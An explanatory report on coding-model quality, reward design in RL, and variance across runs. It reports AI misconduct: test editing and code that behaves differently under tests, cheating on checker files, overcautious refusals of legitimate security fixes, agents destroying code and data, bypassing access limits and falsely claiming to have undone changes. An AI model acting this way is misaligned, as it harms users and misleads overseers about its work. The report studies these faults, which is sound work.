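The category scores are relevant to complaints about bloat. Opus 4.7 earned 2 out of 25 points for leaving a simpler system behind, Opus 4.8 earned 15 and Fable 5 earned 24. The models did less well at removing old code paths and avoiding needless new abstractions, where even Fable 5 earned 13 out of 17. These category scores are less reliable than the totals because Every reconstructed them afterwards to fit the totals.

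The totals are also not very reliable. Every publishes only one selected run per model, and a model that scored 91 once might score 60 on the next attempt. The follow-up instructions also differed between models. Fable 5 ran at a higher effort setting than the others, and GPT-5.5 carried out a plan that Opus 4.7 had written. Two AI graders gave the same run by Opus 4.7 scores of 29 and 38. These differences probably don't fully explain the 57-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, but that gap is based on only two runs. The results show that a 2026 model can produce a rewrite that scores as well as a senior engineer's, but not how bad its rewrites can be.

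### The same developers with different models

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 28 points apart on Every's task, but *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found much smaller differences between them in everyday work. The study compared the same developers' work with and without Fable 5, the stronger model. A US export control directive made Fable 5 unavailable on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8 until it returned on July 1.

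The study compared 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua subtracted the second group's changes in merge rate from the first group's, because a change that appears in both groups on the same day probably has a cause other than Fable 5. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

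Many of these developers did not go back to Fable 5 after the suspension. Only 27% of their pull requests in the following two weeks named it, which dilutes the comparison. For a pull request that used Fable 5, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to its successor, covering 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), and the share of pull requests that failed an automated check, such as a test or a build, changed by +0.3 points (interval −1.4 to +2.0). Where both models in an upgrade had SWE-Bench Pro scores, the newer one had scored 5 to 18 points higher.

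This is weak evidence that the floor is flat, because a merge here means something different than in METR's study. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request was merged in under half an hour. A merge therefore shows that the developer considered the work finished, but gives little indication of whether an independent maintainer would have accepted it.

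Around 95% of pull requests were already merged before the upgrades, so a better model could have raised the rate by at most about 5 points. The upper end of Hua's interval is a rise of only 0.2 points, or about a twenty-fifth of the pull requests that had gone unmerged. Some of those may have failed for reasons that no model could fix, such as a developer changing their mind about a feature.

Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that older models could already do. If so, benchmark gains on hard tasks would have little effect on everyday merge rates, which is consistent with the narrow gap on FrontierCode's easiest tasks. The study also can't detect faults that developers later fix in ordinary changes. It checked how often later pull requests reversed earlier ones and found no difference with Fable 5, but reversals were rare.

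Merge rates can also move in opposite directions for different kinds of work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged rose from quarter to quarter for new functions and user interfaces, but fell gently for documentation and sharply for tests and simulations. Stricter reviewers, harder tasks, or worse code could each explain the falls.

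### Averages and the lower tail

Unlike an average score, an acceptance rate also measures the lower tail of quality, because every output that isn't accepted falls below the standard.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it can show about the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Twiss | How often models hide one particular fault | The frequency of one kind of silent failure |
| METR | The share of patches that maintainers would merge | The share below standard, with a rough order of severity |
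| FrontierCode | The average score, with zero for refused solutions | An upper limit on the share below standard |
| Every | One selected run per model | Nothing about how bad other runs are |
| Hua | The share of pull requests merged within a week | The share that developers themselves don't merge |

A FrontierCode score puts an upper limit on the failure rate, because a solution that fails any blocker scores zero and an accepted solution scores at most 100%. If Claude Opus 5.5 averages 45.5% on version 2.0, at most 54.5% of its solutions failed. If its accepted solutions averaged 80%, the failure rate would be about 43%. Cognition calculates a separate pass rate that would give the exact figure, but headline comparisons mostly use the score.

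More direct measures of the quality floor have begun to appear. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September 2026 benchmark of 34 very long tasks that reports both the average and the worst of five attempts at each task. The worst of five attempts falls, on average, at about the 17th percentile of a model's output quality, so the benchmark will still usually miss very rare failures.

In Pigott's results on 100 expert-written tasks, which model has the higher quality floor depends on the measure. About 17% of runs with Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than 40% of the available credit, compared with 22% for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full credit on all five attempts at 15 tasks, while Opus did so on nine. Both models are recent, so these figures don't show whether the floor has risen since 2025.

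Evidence is scarcest on how the severity of bugs has changed across generations. Kadam cites a report by Sonar, which sells code analysis software, on Java programs written by different models. In that report, a newer model passed more tests than an older one, but its bugs were more severe. This matches the pattern Twiss describes, although Sonar's analyser assigns severity by rule and doesn't measure the harm a bug causes. A related Sonar study found no direct correlation between a model's first-attempt pass rate and the number of issues in the solutions that passed.

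## How reinforcement learning changes which failures occur

Reinforcement learning may explain why a model can pass more tests than its predecessor and still fail in worse ways. RL changes a model's behavior only through a score, so it does not penalize faults that the score leaves out.

### How a score selects a style

The form of RL that compares each attempt with its group's average is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) gives the full formula that turns an attempt's reward *r* into a training signal *A*:

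*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

Here *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. *A* applies to the whole attempt, so a useless check in a passing solution becomes more likely along with the lines that made it pass.

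The reward is often simple. In *Li²SAO* (2026), the system takes a clean copy of a project, applies the model's patch, restores the protected test files in case the model changed them, and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if the patch makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others, and 0 otherwise. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) also scores bug fixes only by whether they pass all the tests.

Suppose a model can solve a kind of task in two styles. Its idiomatic code passes the tests 80% of the time. Its defensive code is 30 lines longer but passes 86% of the time, because the extra checks make up for some mistakes elsewhere. Take a group of 100 attempts, half in each style (real groups are smaller, often 8 or 16). On average 83 attempts pass, so the group's average reward is 0.83. Each pass then gets +0.17 and each failure gets −0.83. These figures leave out the division by *σ*, which doesn't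 change which style scores higher on average.

| Style | From passing attempts | From failing attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic | 40 × 0.17 = 6.8 | 10 × −0.83 = −8.3 | −1.5 |
| Defensive | 43 × 0.17 = 7.3 | 7 × −0.83 = −5.8 | +1.5 |

Training therefore makes the defensive style more common, even though most of the idiomatic solutions passed. The training signal is weak and noisy, but it adds up over many thousands of attempts. With one attempt in each style, only the defensive one passes in 17% of cases and only the idiomatic one in 11%. In the other 72%, both pass or both fail, and the model learns nothing.

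If the reward subtracts a penalty *c* for each extra line, defensive code earns 0.86 − 30*c* on average, while idiomatic code still earns 0.80. The two are equal when *c* is 0.06 / 30, or 0.002, and with any larger penalty idiomatic code earns more. At 0.003, for example, defensive code earns 0.77.

However, the right penalty varies by task. On another task, 30 lines of necessary checks might raise the pass rate by only 3 points because the tests rarely exercise them. A penalty above 0.001 per line would teach the model to leave those checks out, so the 0.003 penalty that fixes the first task would make the code for the second worse.

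GRPO may also favour length by penalizing each token less in longer failed attempts. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) describes a version that averages the training signal for each attempt over its tokens. For a failure with a signal of −0.83, the penalty per token is therefore 0.0083 if the attempt is 100 tokens long, but only 0.0021 if it is 400. Research that Kadam summarizes found that GRPO lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. That finding covers whole responses, including any reasoning, so it may not apply to the code itself.

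### How error masking passes a test

Suppose a school canteen wants a web page that lists its dishes with their allergens. The model writes code that loads a spreadsheet into `TABLE`, and then a function that looks up each dish. Here are two versions of the function:

```python
def allergens(dish):          # version 1: an unknown dish stops the program
    return TABLE[dish]

def allergens(dish):          # version 2: an unknown dish has no allergens
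    try:
        return TABLE[dish]
    except KeyError:
        return []
```

The reward depends on this test:

```python
def test_menu_shows_every_dish():
    page = render_menu(["soup", "satay"])
    assert "soup" in page and "satay" in page
```

Suppose the loading code has a bug that drops the last row of the spreadsheet, which is for the satay, a dish that contains peanuts. With version 1, the program stops with an error, the test fails and the reward is 0. With version 2, the page shows the satay as having no allergens, the test passes and the reward is 1.

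If the model gets the loading code right 80% of the time, version 1 passes 80% of the time and version 2 always passes, but both show the correct allergens only 80% of the time. RL would raise the pass rate by 20 percentage points here without making the page more accurate.

A second test that checks for the word "peanuts" would remove this advantage, because both versions would then pass 80% of the time, but training still wouldn't favor version 1. It would do so only if a test required an error, for instance by asking for a dish that isn't in the table and checking that the program raises one.

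Real training data contains similar gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes patches that passed their tests although they differed from the correct fix in harmful ways. One removed two security checks from code that issues access tokens, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 required components. For 55 of 60 patches, an automated tool wrote a test that the correct fix passes and the faulty patch fails, so better tests were usually possible.

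### Three explanations for the same faults

The programmer whose 2025 post inspired the breadth-first search example attributes over-defensive code to training that rewards passing tests. Such training penalizes bugs heavily and redundant checks little or not at all.

Twiss instead suspects training on whether users accept the code. At least one company does train on such signals. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses them for Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

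0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that this made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Users will usually notice a crash in that time but may not notice a wrong number in a monthly report, so this training could favour silent failures, as Twiss suggests. Neither measure would detect a silent failure, so this is an inference.

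Other products use acceptance less directly. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes RL for Copilot's inline suggestions in which a language model grades each suggestion as good or bad. Microsoft then uses acceptances and dismissals to compare models in live experiments, so users' reactions can still influence which model it releases. None of this shows what caused the results in Twiss's test, which used ChatGPT.

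Preference training could have a similar effect. *AIRA* (2026) hypothesizes that human raters penalize a crash more than a wrong answer from a program that finishes. If so, models may learn to mask errors before any test-based RL begins.

Models may also learn these habits from earlier AI-written code. Someone who replied to the 2025 post expected such code to make up much of later models' pretraining data, which would make the style hard to remove even before RL starts.

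The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | When the fault should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for passing tests | After test-based RL, mostly in whatever the tests miss | Scoring what the tests miss |
| Users' acceptance | After training on users' responses, mostly in faults that users notice late | Waiting longer before scoring an edit |
| Earlier AI code | Before any RL | Removing AI-written code from the training data |

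One experiment could test all three explanations. Researchers would train one model on public code from before 2021 and another on recent code, then make three copies of each. One copy would get RL with test rewards, another RL with user feedback, and the third no RL. If the models trained on recent code wrote defensive code without any RL, the training data would be at least partly responsible. If only the copies trained on test rewards did so, regardless of their data, the rewards would be responsible. More than one explanation could be right. For example, models might pick up a habit from data that RL then strengthens.

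### Code quality and RL in released models

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured how much correct code a model rewrites while fixing a bug. They took 400 short, working Python functions, added one or two small bugs to each, and asked models to fix them. Because they had added the bugs themselves, they knew the smallest correct repair for each function. They defined excess edit as the share of the function that the model changed minus the share that the smallest repair changes. A value of 0.30 means the model changed roughly an extra 30% of the function.

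In one case, a one-line repair was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks, type conversions and handling for missing values. Both repairs passed the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues also had a model classify the 530 passing repairs with the largest excess edits, and it labeled 64.2% of them as adding broad validation, checks or fallbacks.

The results for successive models, with extended reasoning off or at its minimum, differ by company:

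| Model | Repairs that pass | Excess edit | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 0.278 | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.0% | 0.151 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.8% | 0.310 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 0.397 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.79 |

Added complexity is a score for extra branches and nesting. Excess edits fell by three-quarters from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.7. For OpenAI's models, they rose with GPT-5 and then returned to about the level of GPT-4.1. Both companies use RL, so RL alone does not determine how many excess edits a model makes. The companies may use different rewards or data, but neither publishes enough detail to tell.

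DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a closer comparison because they share a base model and R1 had much more RL. R1 fixed slightly more of the bugs (82.0% vs. 80.0%) and made larger excess edits (0.232 vs. 0.201), but it added less complexity (0.67 vs. 0.80). These results only weakly support the idea that RL makes code bulkier, and other parts of the two models' training also differed.

Models can also make smaller repairs than they do by default. When Zhu and colleagues instructed models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess edit fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. So at least part of the problem is default behavior rather than a lack of ability, which makes it more plausible that training could change it.

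### Reward hacking

Models sometimes pass tests by breaking their instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by altering each task's tests to contradict its written description. The researchers told the models to follow the description, and to stop and report the problem if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by breaking these instructions.

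GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks in which one test had been changed to expect a wrong value, and 2.9% of the time on short programming problems changed in the same way. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that behaved differently when the tests ran it.

Cheating rates also depended on the setup. On short problems with two tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5's rate ranged from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with a strict one. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, its rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag the task for a human, but this option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on ordinary tasks.

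These rates describe models from 2025, and testing finished models cannot show whether RL caused them to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested two models on ImpossibleBench before and after RL. Ordinary coding RL made both models cheat less on the SWE-bench tasks. On the short problems, the first model stayed at 0.5% and the second rose to 6.4%. After RL on tasks designed to reward cheating, those rates were 52% and 13%, respectively. The effect of RL therefore depended heavily on whether training rewarded cheating. But even ordinary RL raised the first model's rate on another reward-hacking test from 23% to 30%.

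Cheating can also start with the examples a model imitates before RL. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave small models arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could also edit the file that checked their answers. The reward depended on that file, but the researchers separately checked whether the answers were correct.

When eight models went straight into RL, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the other models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, involved cheating. After the same RL as before, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of the puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did. In another experiment, with the number of examples fixed, models began cheating sooner when more of the examples showed cheating.

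Although it comes from small models and an artificial task, this controlled result shows that RL can greatly amplify a habit that is rare in the training data. Defensive code could spread the same way if earlier AI-written code contains it, but Khalifa and colleagues did not test that.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests models on tasks that have honest solutions but also offer shortcuts, such as using leftover grading files. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went directly from the base model to RL, did so in 13.9%. Thaman calls this comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after the base model, not only in RL.

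Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never took shortcuts on the standard tasks, so a model can go through RL without this habit becoming common. On harder versions of the tasks, they took shortcuts 1.8% and 1.2% of the time. All 13 models in the study took shortcuts more often on the harder versions, and the rate reached 22.3% for R1-Zero. A low rate on easy tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the quality floor on difficult ones.

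### Adding quality to the reward

The clearest evidence that rewards affect code style comes from experiments that train the same model with different rewards. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to repair bugs. In their main version, a failed repair earned −0.2 and a passing one earned 0.1 minus its excess edit. A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 therefore earned 0.05, while one with an excess of 0.30 earned −0.2, no better than a failure. They then tested each version on kinds of bugs that were absent from its training:

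| Reward | Repairs that pass | Excess edit | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Small edits only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.28 |
| Small edits and low complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.77 |
| Passing tests and small edits | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.19 |

Adding the edit penalty to the test reward cut excess edits by almost three-quarters. The pass rate went up, and the model's score on a general programming benchmark stayed about the same. A penalty on complexity backfired, possibly because the measure is too coarse for small repairs. These figures only compare different rewards, so they don't show that test-only RL made repairs bulkier than before training.

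The model also made smaller edits when fixing real bugs in Java, which this training did not include. Excess edits fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while the share of bugs fixed barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. Both shares are low because the model is small. The correct repair was local in all of these tests, so the same reward might discourage a larger redesign when a program needs one.

Robeyns and Aitchison tried a broader quality reward. They combined several analysis tools into one program that looks for problems such as unused code, security holes and overly broad exception handling. It gives each problem a weight from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the weights add up to *W*, the quality score is 1 / (1 + *W*). The full reward is

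0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality,

where format is a score for presenting the code properly and correctness is the share of tests that pass. They trained three small models with and without the quality term:

| Model | Quality without → with | Correctness without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
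| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Human evaluators compared 159 pairs of solutions from the two versions of Qwen without being told which was which. They preferred the solution from the version trained for quality 78.6% of the time, so the improvement wasn't limited to the automatic score.

The reward formula may explain why OLMo got worse at passing tests. A program that fails every test but has perfect format and quality earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. A fully correct program earns 0.5 plus half its quality score, so it earns more than the failing program only if its quality score is above 0.4. Writing clean code that doesn't work may be easier for a weak model than solving the problem.

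One of the examples in the paper also shows how hard it is to specify quality. The model trained without the quality term caught an indexing error that could not occur. The model trained with it left that out but began its function like this:

```python
if not data:
    return 0
```

The rest of the function already returns 0 for an empty list, so this check is redundant too. With the quality reward, the model dropped one unnecessary precaution but added another that the analysis tools did not penalize.

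Speed follows a similar pattern. In *RLPF* (2026), a model trained only for correctness passed 50.0% of 306 programming tasks, close to the rate for a model also trained for speed, but many of its programs stayed slow. Rewarding both correctness and speed gave the best results, while rewarding speed alone produced a pass rate of only 37.9%.

Kadam compared quality-oriented training with a simple alternative, in which an ordinary model writes several solutions and an analyzer helps pick the best. The trained models were clearly better only on issue counts from the analyzers used in their training. A quality reward may therefore improve the measure it uses more than the code itself.

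### Whether better graders would raise the floor

Another reply to the 2025 post argued that if graders reward sloppy code, developers should improve the graders, which is a straightforward engineering problem. On this view, RL makes a model more reliable at whatever the reward measures, and today's faults occur because companies are rushing. The experiments with edit penalties support this view, since a small change to the reward greatly reduced one kind of fault.

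Developers can also improve the tests without measuring quality. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses an AI agent to find training tasks with vague instructions or with tests that don't match the instructions. Some tests required the program to reproduce a typo. Removing such tasks made the rewards more reliable without hurting results on a standard benchmark. In Thaman's study, stricter checks and less access to files cut shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8% across all models, while task success barely changed. Thaman applied these measures to finished models, but developers could use them in training environments too.

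How a reward combines its parts also matters. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using tests as the main reward where available, and scoring secondary qualities only for code that passes. This would prevent the problem in Robeyns and Aitchison's formula, because a program that fails every test would get no credit for being clean.

Cursor's experience is more mixed. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those attempts instead of scoring them badly. Cursor fixed that, then found that Composer was avoiding risky edits by asking users unnecessary questions. The company noticed because the number of edits fell sharply, and changed the reward again. Both fixes worked, but each depended on someone noticing the problem, and a gradual increase in needless checks would be harder to notice than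 a sudden fall in edits.

Models can exploit measures of structure in similar ways. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues mention models that split code into artificially small functions to get a better complexity score. This would also improve the erosion score that Sebastian uses, even if the code became harder to read. Language models can grade qualities that a formula can't capture, though not always reliably. The Copilot team suspected that one grader would judge less well if it had to enforce correctness, necessity and several other requirements at once, so it added grading for particular faults.

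Rare failures are also a problem because RL raises the average reward, while the quality floor depends on the worst outputs. Suppose a habit raises the pass rate by 6 points but destroys a user's data once in 1,000 attempts. If a pass scores 1 and data loss scores 0, like any other failure, the data loss lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, so the habit still raises it by almost 0.06. The data loss would have to score about −60 to cancel the benefit. With groups of 16 attempts, only about 1.6% of groups would include a case of data loss. Better graders could reduce common faults fairly easily, but reducing rare disasters would also require severe penalties and training tasks that provoke the failure often enough for the model to learn from it.

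### The prediction that maintenance would make code clean

Another person who replied to the 2025 post blamed training that never required models to maintain their own code. They predicted that code would become very clean once models had to work on it over longer periods.

In the worked example, defensive code leads idiomatic code by 6 points on the first task. Suppose its 30 extra lines lower the pass rate by 3 points on each later task in the same codebase. The lead is gone after two later tasks, and after three the idiomatic code is ahead by 3 points in total. If the reward covers all four tasks, training will favour the idiomatic style even without an explicit penalty for length.

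Most published training methods don't make a model work with code it wrote in earlier tasks. In both *Li²SAO* and *Kimi-Dev*, the model fixes a bug in an existing project and receives a reward, but the code it leaves behind has no effect on its next task. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* points out that benchmarks have the same gap when they start every task from the developers' code, because an agent never has to deal with its own earlier changes. Leading labs may already train models on longer projects without saying so.

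Agents that have to extend their own code still tend to make it worse. Kadam reports that on SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly add features to their own programs, verbosity and erosion rose in most runs. Instructions about quality made the agents' initial code cleaner but did not slow the decline. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) found that agents spent more effort redoing work and recovering from errors as problems built up in the code. Some began making frantic changes, and others gave up early.

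The predicted cleanup hasn't arrived, but nobody has publicly tested the training that was supposed to cause it. Even if that training works, the resulting code may not suit human readers. Rewarding later success favours code that the model itself can maintain, and a model that can read a 2,000-line function in seconds gains less from splitting it up. The person who predicted the cleanup expected it to be temporary, with models eventually adopting whatever designs work best for teams of agents.

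## Why the same assistant succeeds once and fails the next time

Training makes some faults more likely than others, but it doesn't determine which ones appear in a given run. The same request to the same model can produce a clean change on one attempt and code that hides an error on the next. Some of this variation is random, and the rest comes from changes to wording, settings and software, which users or companies often make without expecting them to affect the code.

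### How small error rates add up

The arithmetic for an agent's 20-step task also applies to 20 separate changes. If each change has a 95% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, all 20 are acceptable only 36% of the time. To raise that to 90%, the rate per change has to be about 99.5% (the twentieth root of 0.9). That 4.5-point rise means cutting failures from one change in 20 to about one in 200.

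Real errors are seldom independent, because some projects are harder than others. Imagine an assistant whose changes are acceptable 99% of the time in nine projects out of ten, but only 59% of the time in the tenth. Its overall rate is still 95%. The chance that 20 changes to one randomly chosen project are all acceptable is now

0.9 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.59²⁰ ≈ 0.74.

| | Independent errors | Errors concentrated in one project in ten |
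|---|---|---|
| Acceptable changes overall | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that all 20 are acceptable | 36% | 74% |
| Average number of bad changes, if there are any | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Chance that a second attempt works after a failure | 95% | 66% |

When failures are correlated, a batch is more likely to have no bad changes, but a batch that has any tends to have more of them. Most users of this assistant would rarely see a bad change, while those with the hard project would see about eight in every 20. This may be one reason programmers disagree so much about the quality floor. Retrying also helps less, because a failure suggests that the project is a hard one.

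The exam by Kelly and colleagues shows how this works in practice, although it asks simple questions and does not test coding. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right 49% of the time when given four tries at each of four similar questions, but it did so 80.5% of the time. Nearly all of the difference arises because the model tended to get a particular question either right every time or wrong every time. It answered the same question correctly on all four tries in 93.8% of cases. If its errors were independent from one variant of a question to another, it would get all four variants right on every try 77% of the time (0.938⁴). That is close to the measured 80.5%, so errors across variants were almost independent. A model that handles one version of a task can therefore still fail on a near-copy.

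Small differences between models grow in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries had to be right, although refusals to answer account for about four of those points. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam probably overstates the problem for programming, which is mostly text. The top nine models answered 83% to 97% of the questions without images correctly on all 16 tries.

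### Random sampling

The software around a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1.

For example, a model might be writing the code that handles a failed database query, with a 90% probability of raising an error and a 10% probability of returning zero, which would hide the failure. At a temperature of 1, one run in ten hides it. At 0.5, the probability of raising an error is 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or 98.8%, so about one run in 80 hides the failure. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so every run raises the error. But a low temperature only makes the most likely choice more common, so if the two probabilities were reversed, every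 run at a temperature of 0 would hide the failure.

Even a temperature of zero doesn't make a model fully repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their tasks five times at this setting, and the results still varied. One cause is rounding. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. The servers that run language models process many people's requests together, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how busy they are. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one comes first, and all the later text then builds on a different choice. A coding agent may write many thousands of tokens on one task, so it has many chances to hit a near-tie. (Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so Rabanser and colleagues ran them at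 the default.)

One study scores consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five gets only 0.36. All 15 models had room to improve on this measure, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can do a task in more ways. Overall reliability, which also includes coping with rewording, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. The tasks were customer service and general research rather than programming, and the newest models were from mid-2026.

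There is a little evidence that later models vary less. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, a company whose product builds apps from written requests reports "far less variance run to run" on its hardest coding tasks. The company gives no figures, and a model's launch page would probably leave out unhappy customers.

### Wording and context

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 tasks in a web application built with the Ruby on Rails framework. Each model attempts each task three times, and hidden tests check the results. Claude Fable 5 completed 57 of its 63 runs. Three of its six failures were on a single task, which asked the model to fix a list of security flaws and was phrased like the report of a penetration test (an authorized attack on a company's own systems). Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every flaw when given the same report.

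Fable 5 failed because it refused the task, not because it lacked skill. In an earlier round, Kryukov and Petrov found that Gemini 3.7 Flash also refused to fix a different flaw, which lets attackers redirect a site's visitors to another address. They blame the wording of the bug report. Both requests were for legitimate defensive work, so a programmer who gets such a refusal would probably do better to reword the request than to repeat it.

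Failures clustered on particular tasks even where nobody reported a refusal. Fable 5.1 attempted 21 tasks three times each and completed 58 of the 63 runs. It passed 20 tasks at least once, so three of its five failures were on the one remaining task. If the failures were random, three would fall on the same task only about once in 190 times. Claude Opus 5, which had the same score, also failed that task. Because failures cluster this way, Kryukov and Petrov advise treating each score as 21 observations, with about five points of noise either way. Fable 5.1 had completed around 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs, compared with 92% in the official one.

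Ordinary rewording also affects results. When Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each instruction, many models did worse, and some much worse than others. The same agents coped well with faults that sound more serious, such as tools that timed out. On the exam by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant of a question. In total, 78 of 108 attempts at that variant failed, compared with 11 of 324 attempts at the other three variants combined. Switching to a different company's model would have been little help with that variant.

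A model's context, the text it works from, also changes during a session. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* includes 89 incidents in which agents lost track of earlier instructions or of the state of the project. In one, an agent relied on an eight-day-old documentation file and tried to overwrite a working production system with redundant code.

### Edits made against instructions

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* mainly studies severe failures. It searched 16,586 issues that users had posted about coding tools and confirmed 547 in which an agent caused harm during ordinary work. It rated 326 of these high or critical. A high rating means severe damage that people could repair with a lot of manual work, and a critical rating means immediate and irreversible harm. In 134 of the incidents the agent destroyed something, such as files or data, and in 100 it got around a limit on its access.

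In September 2025, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the user objected, the agent falsely reported that it had undone the change and that a comparison with the original showed no differences. The agent had also added a library without checking that it would run on the hosting service, and this crashed the live system and forced an emergency rollback.

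In another case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, which had taken 23 days to produce, and replaced them with code that didn't work. A third agent set up a $375-a-month database for a small development project. The user got no warning and found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

These incidents show how far below the average the worst outputs can be. They also show that an agent's own account of its work is weak evidence, since in 86 of them the agent claimed to have done something it had not. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the sessions that went well, and people are more likely to report a deleted codebase than a needless wrapper.

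### More reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they write while working through a problem. More effort usually improves results. On the exam by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 35.3% of questions correctly on all 16 tries at low effort and 67.6% at maximum. But Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at its lowest and highest settings.

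Extra effort can make an assistant's results worse. FrontierCode grades whether a change is fit to merge. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, a technical report by Anthropic, the model scored highest on the main tasks of version 1.1 at medium effort, with 53.4%, and its score fell above high effort. The model was making changes the task didn't require, such as tidying up nearby code, which the benchmark penalizes even when they are improvements. A brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task recovered the lost performance on most of the affected tasks, so the model could do the work properly at those settings but didn't by default.

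The published scores don't show this effect because Lu and colleagues report each model at its best effort level. A team that runs Opus 5 at maximum effort without the extra instruction should expect a score below 53.4%. Other models respond differently. According to the newsletter criticalinsights, on the benchmark's hardest tasks Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 31% at maximum, GPT-5.5 stayed at 5% to 6%, and Claude Opus 4.8 dropped slightly at the top setting.

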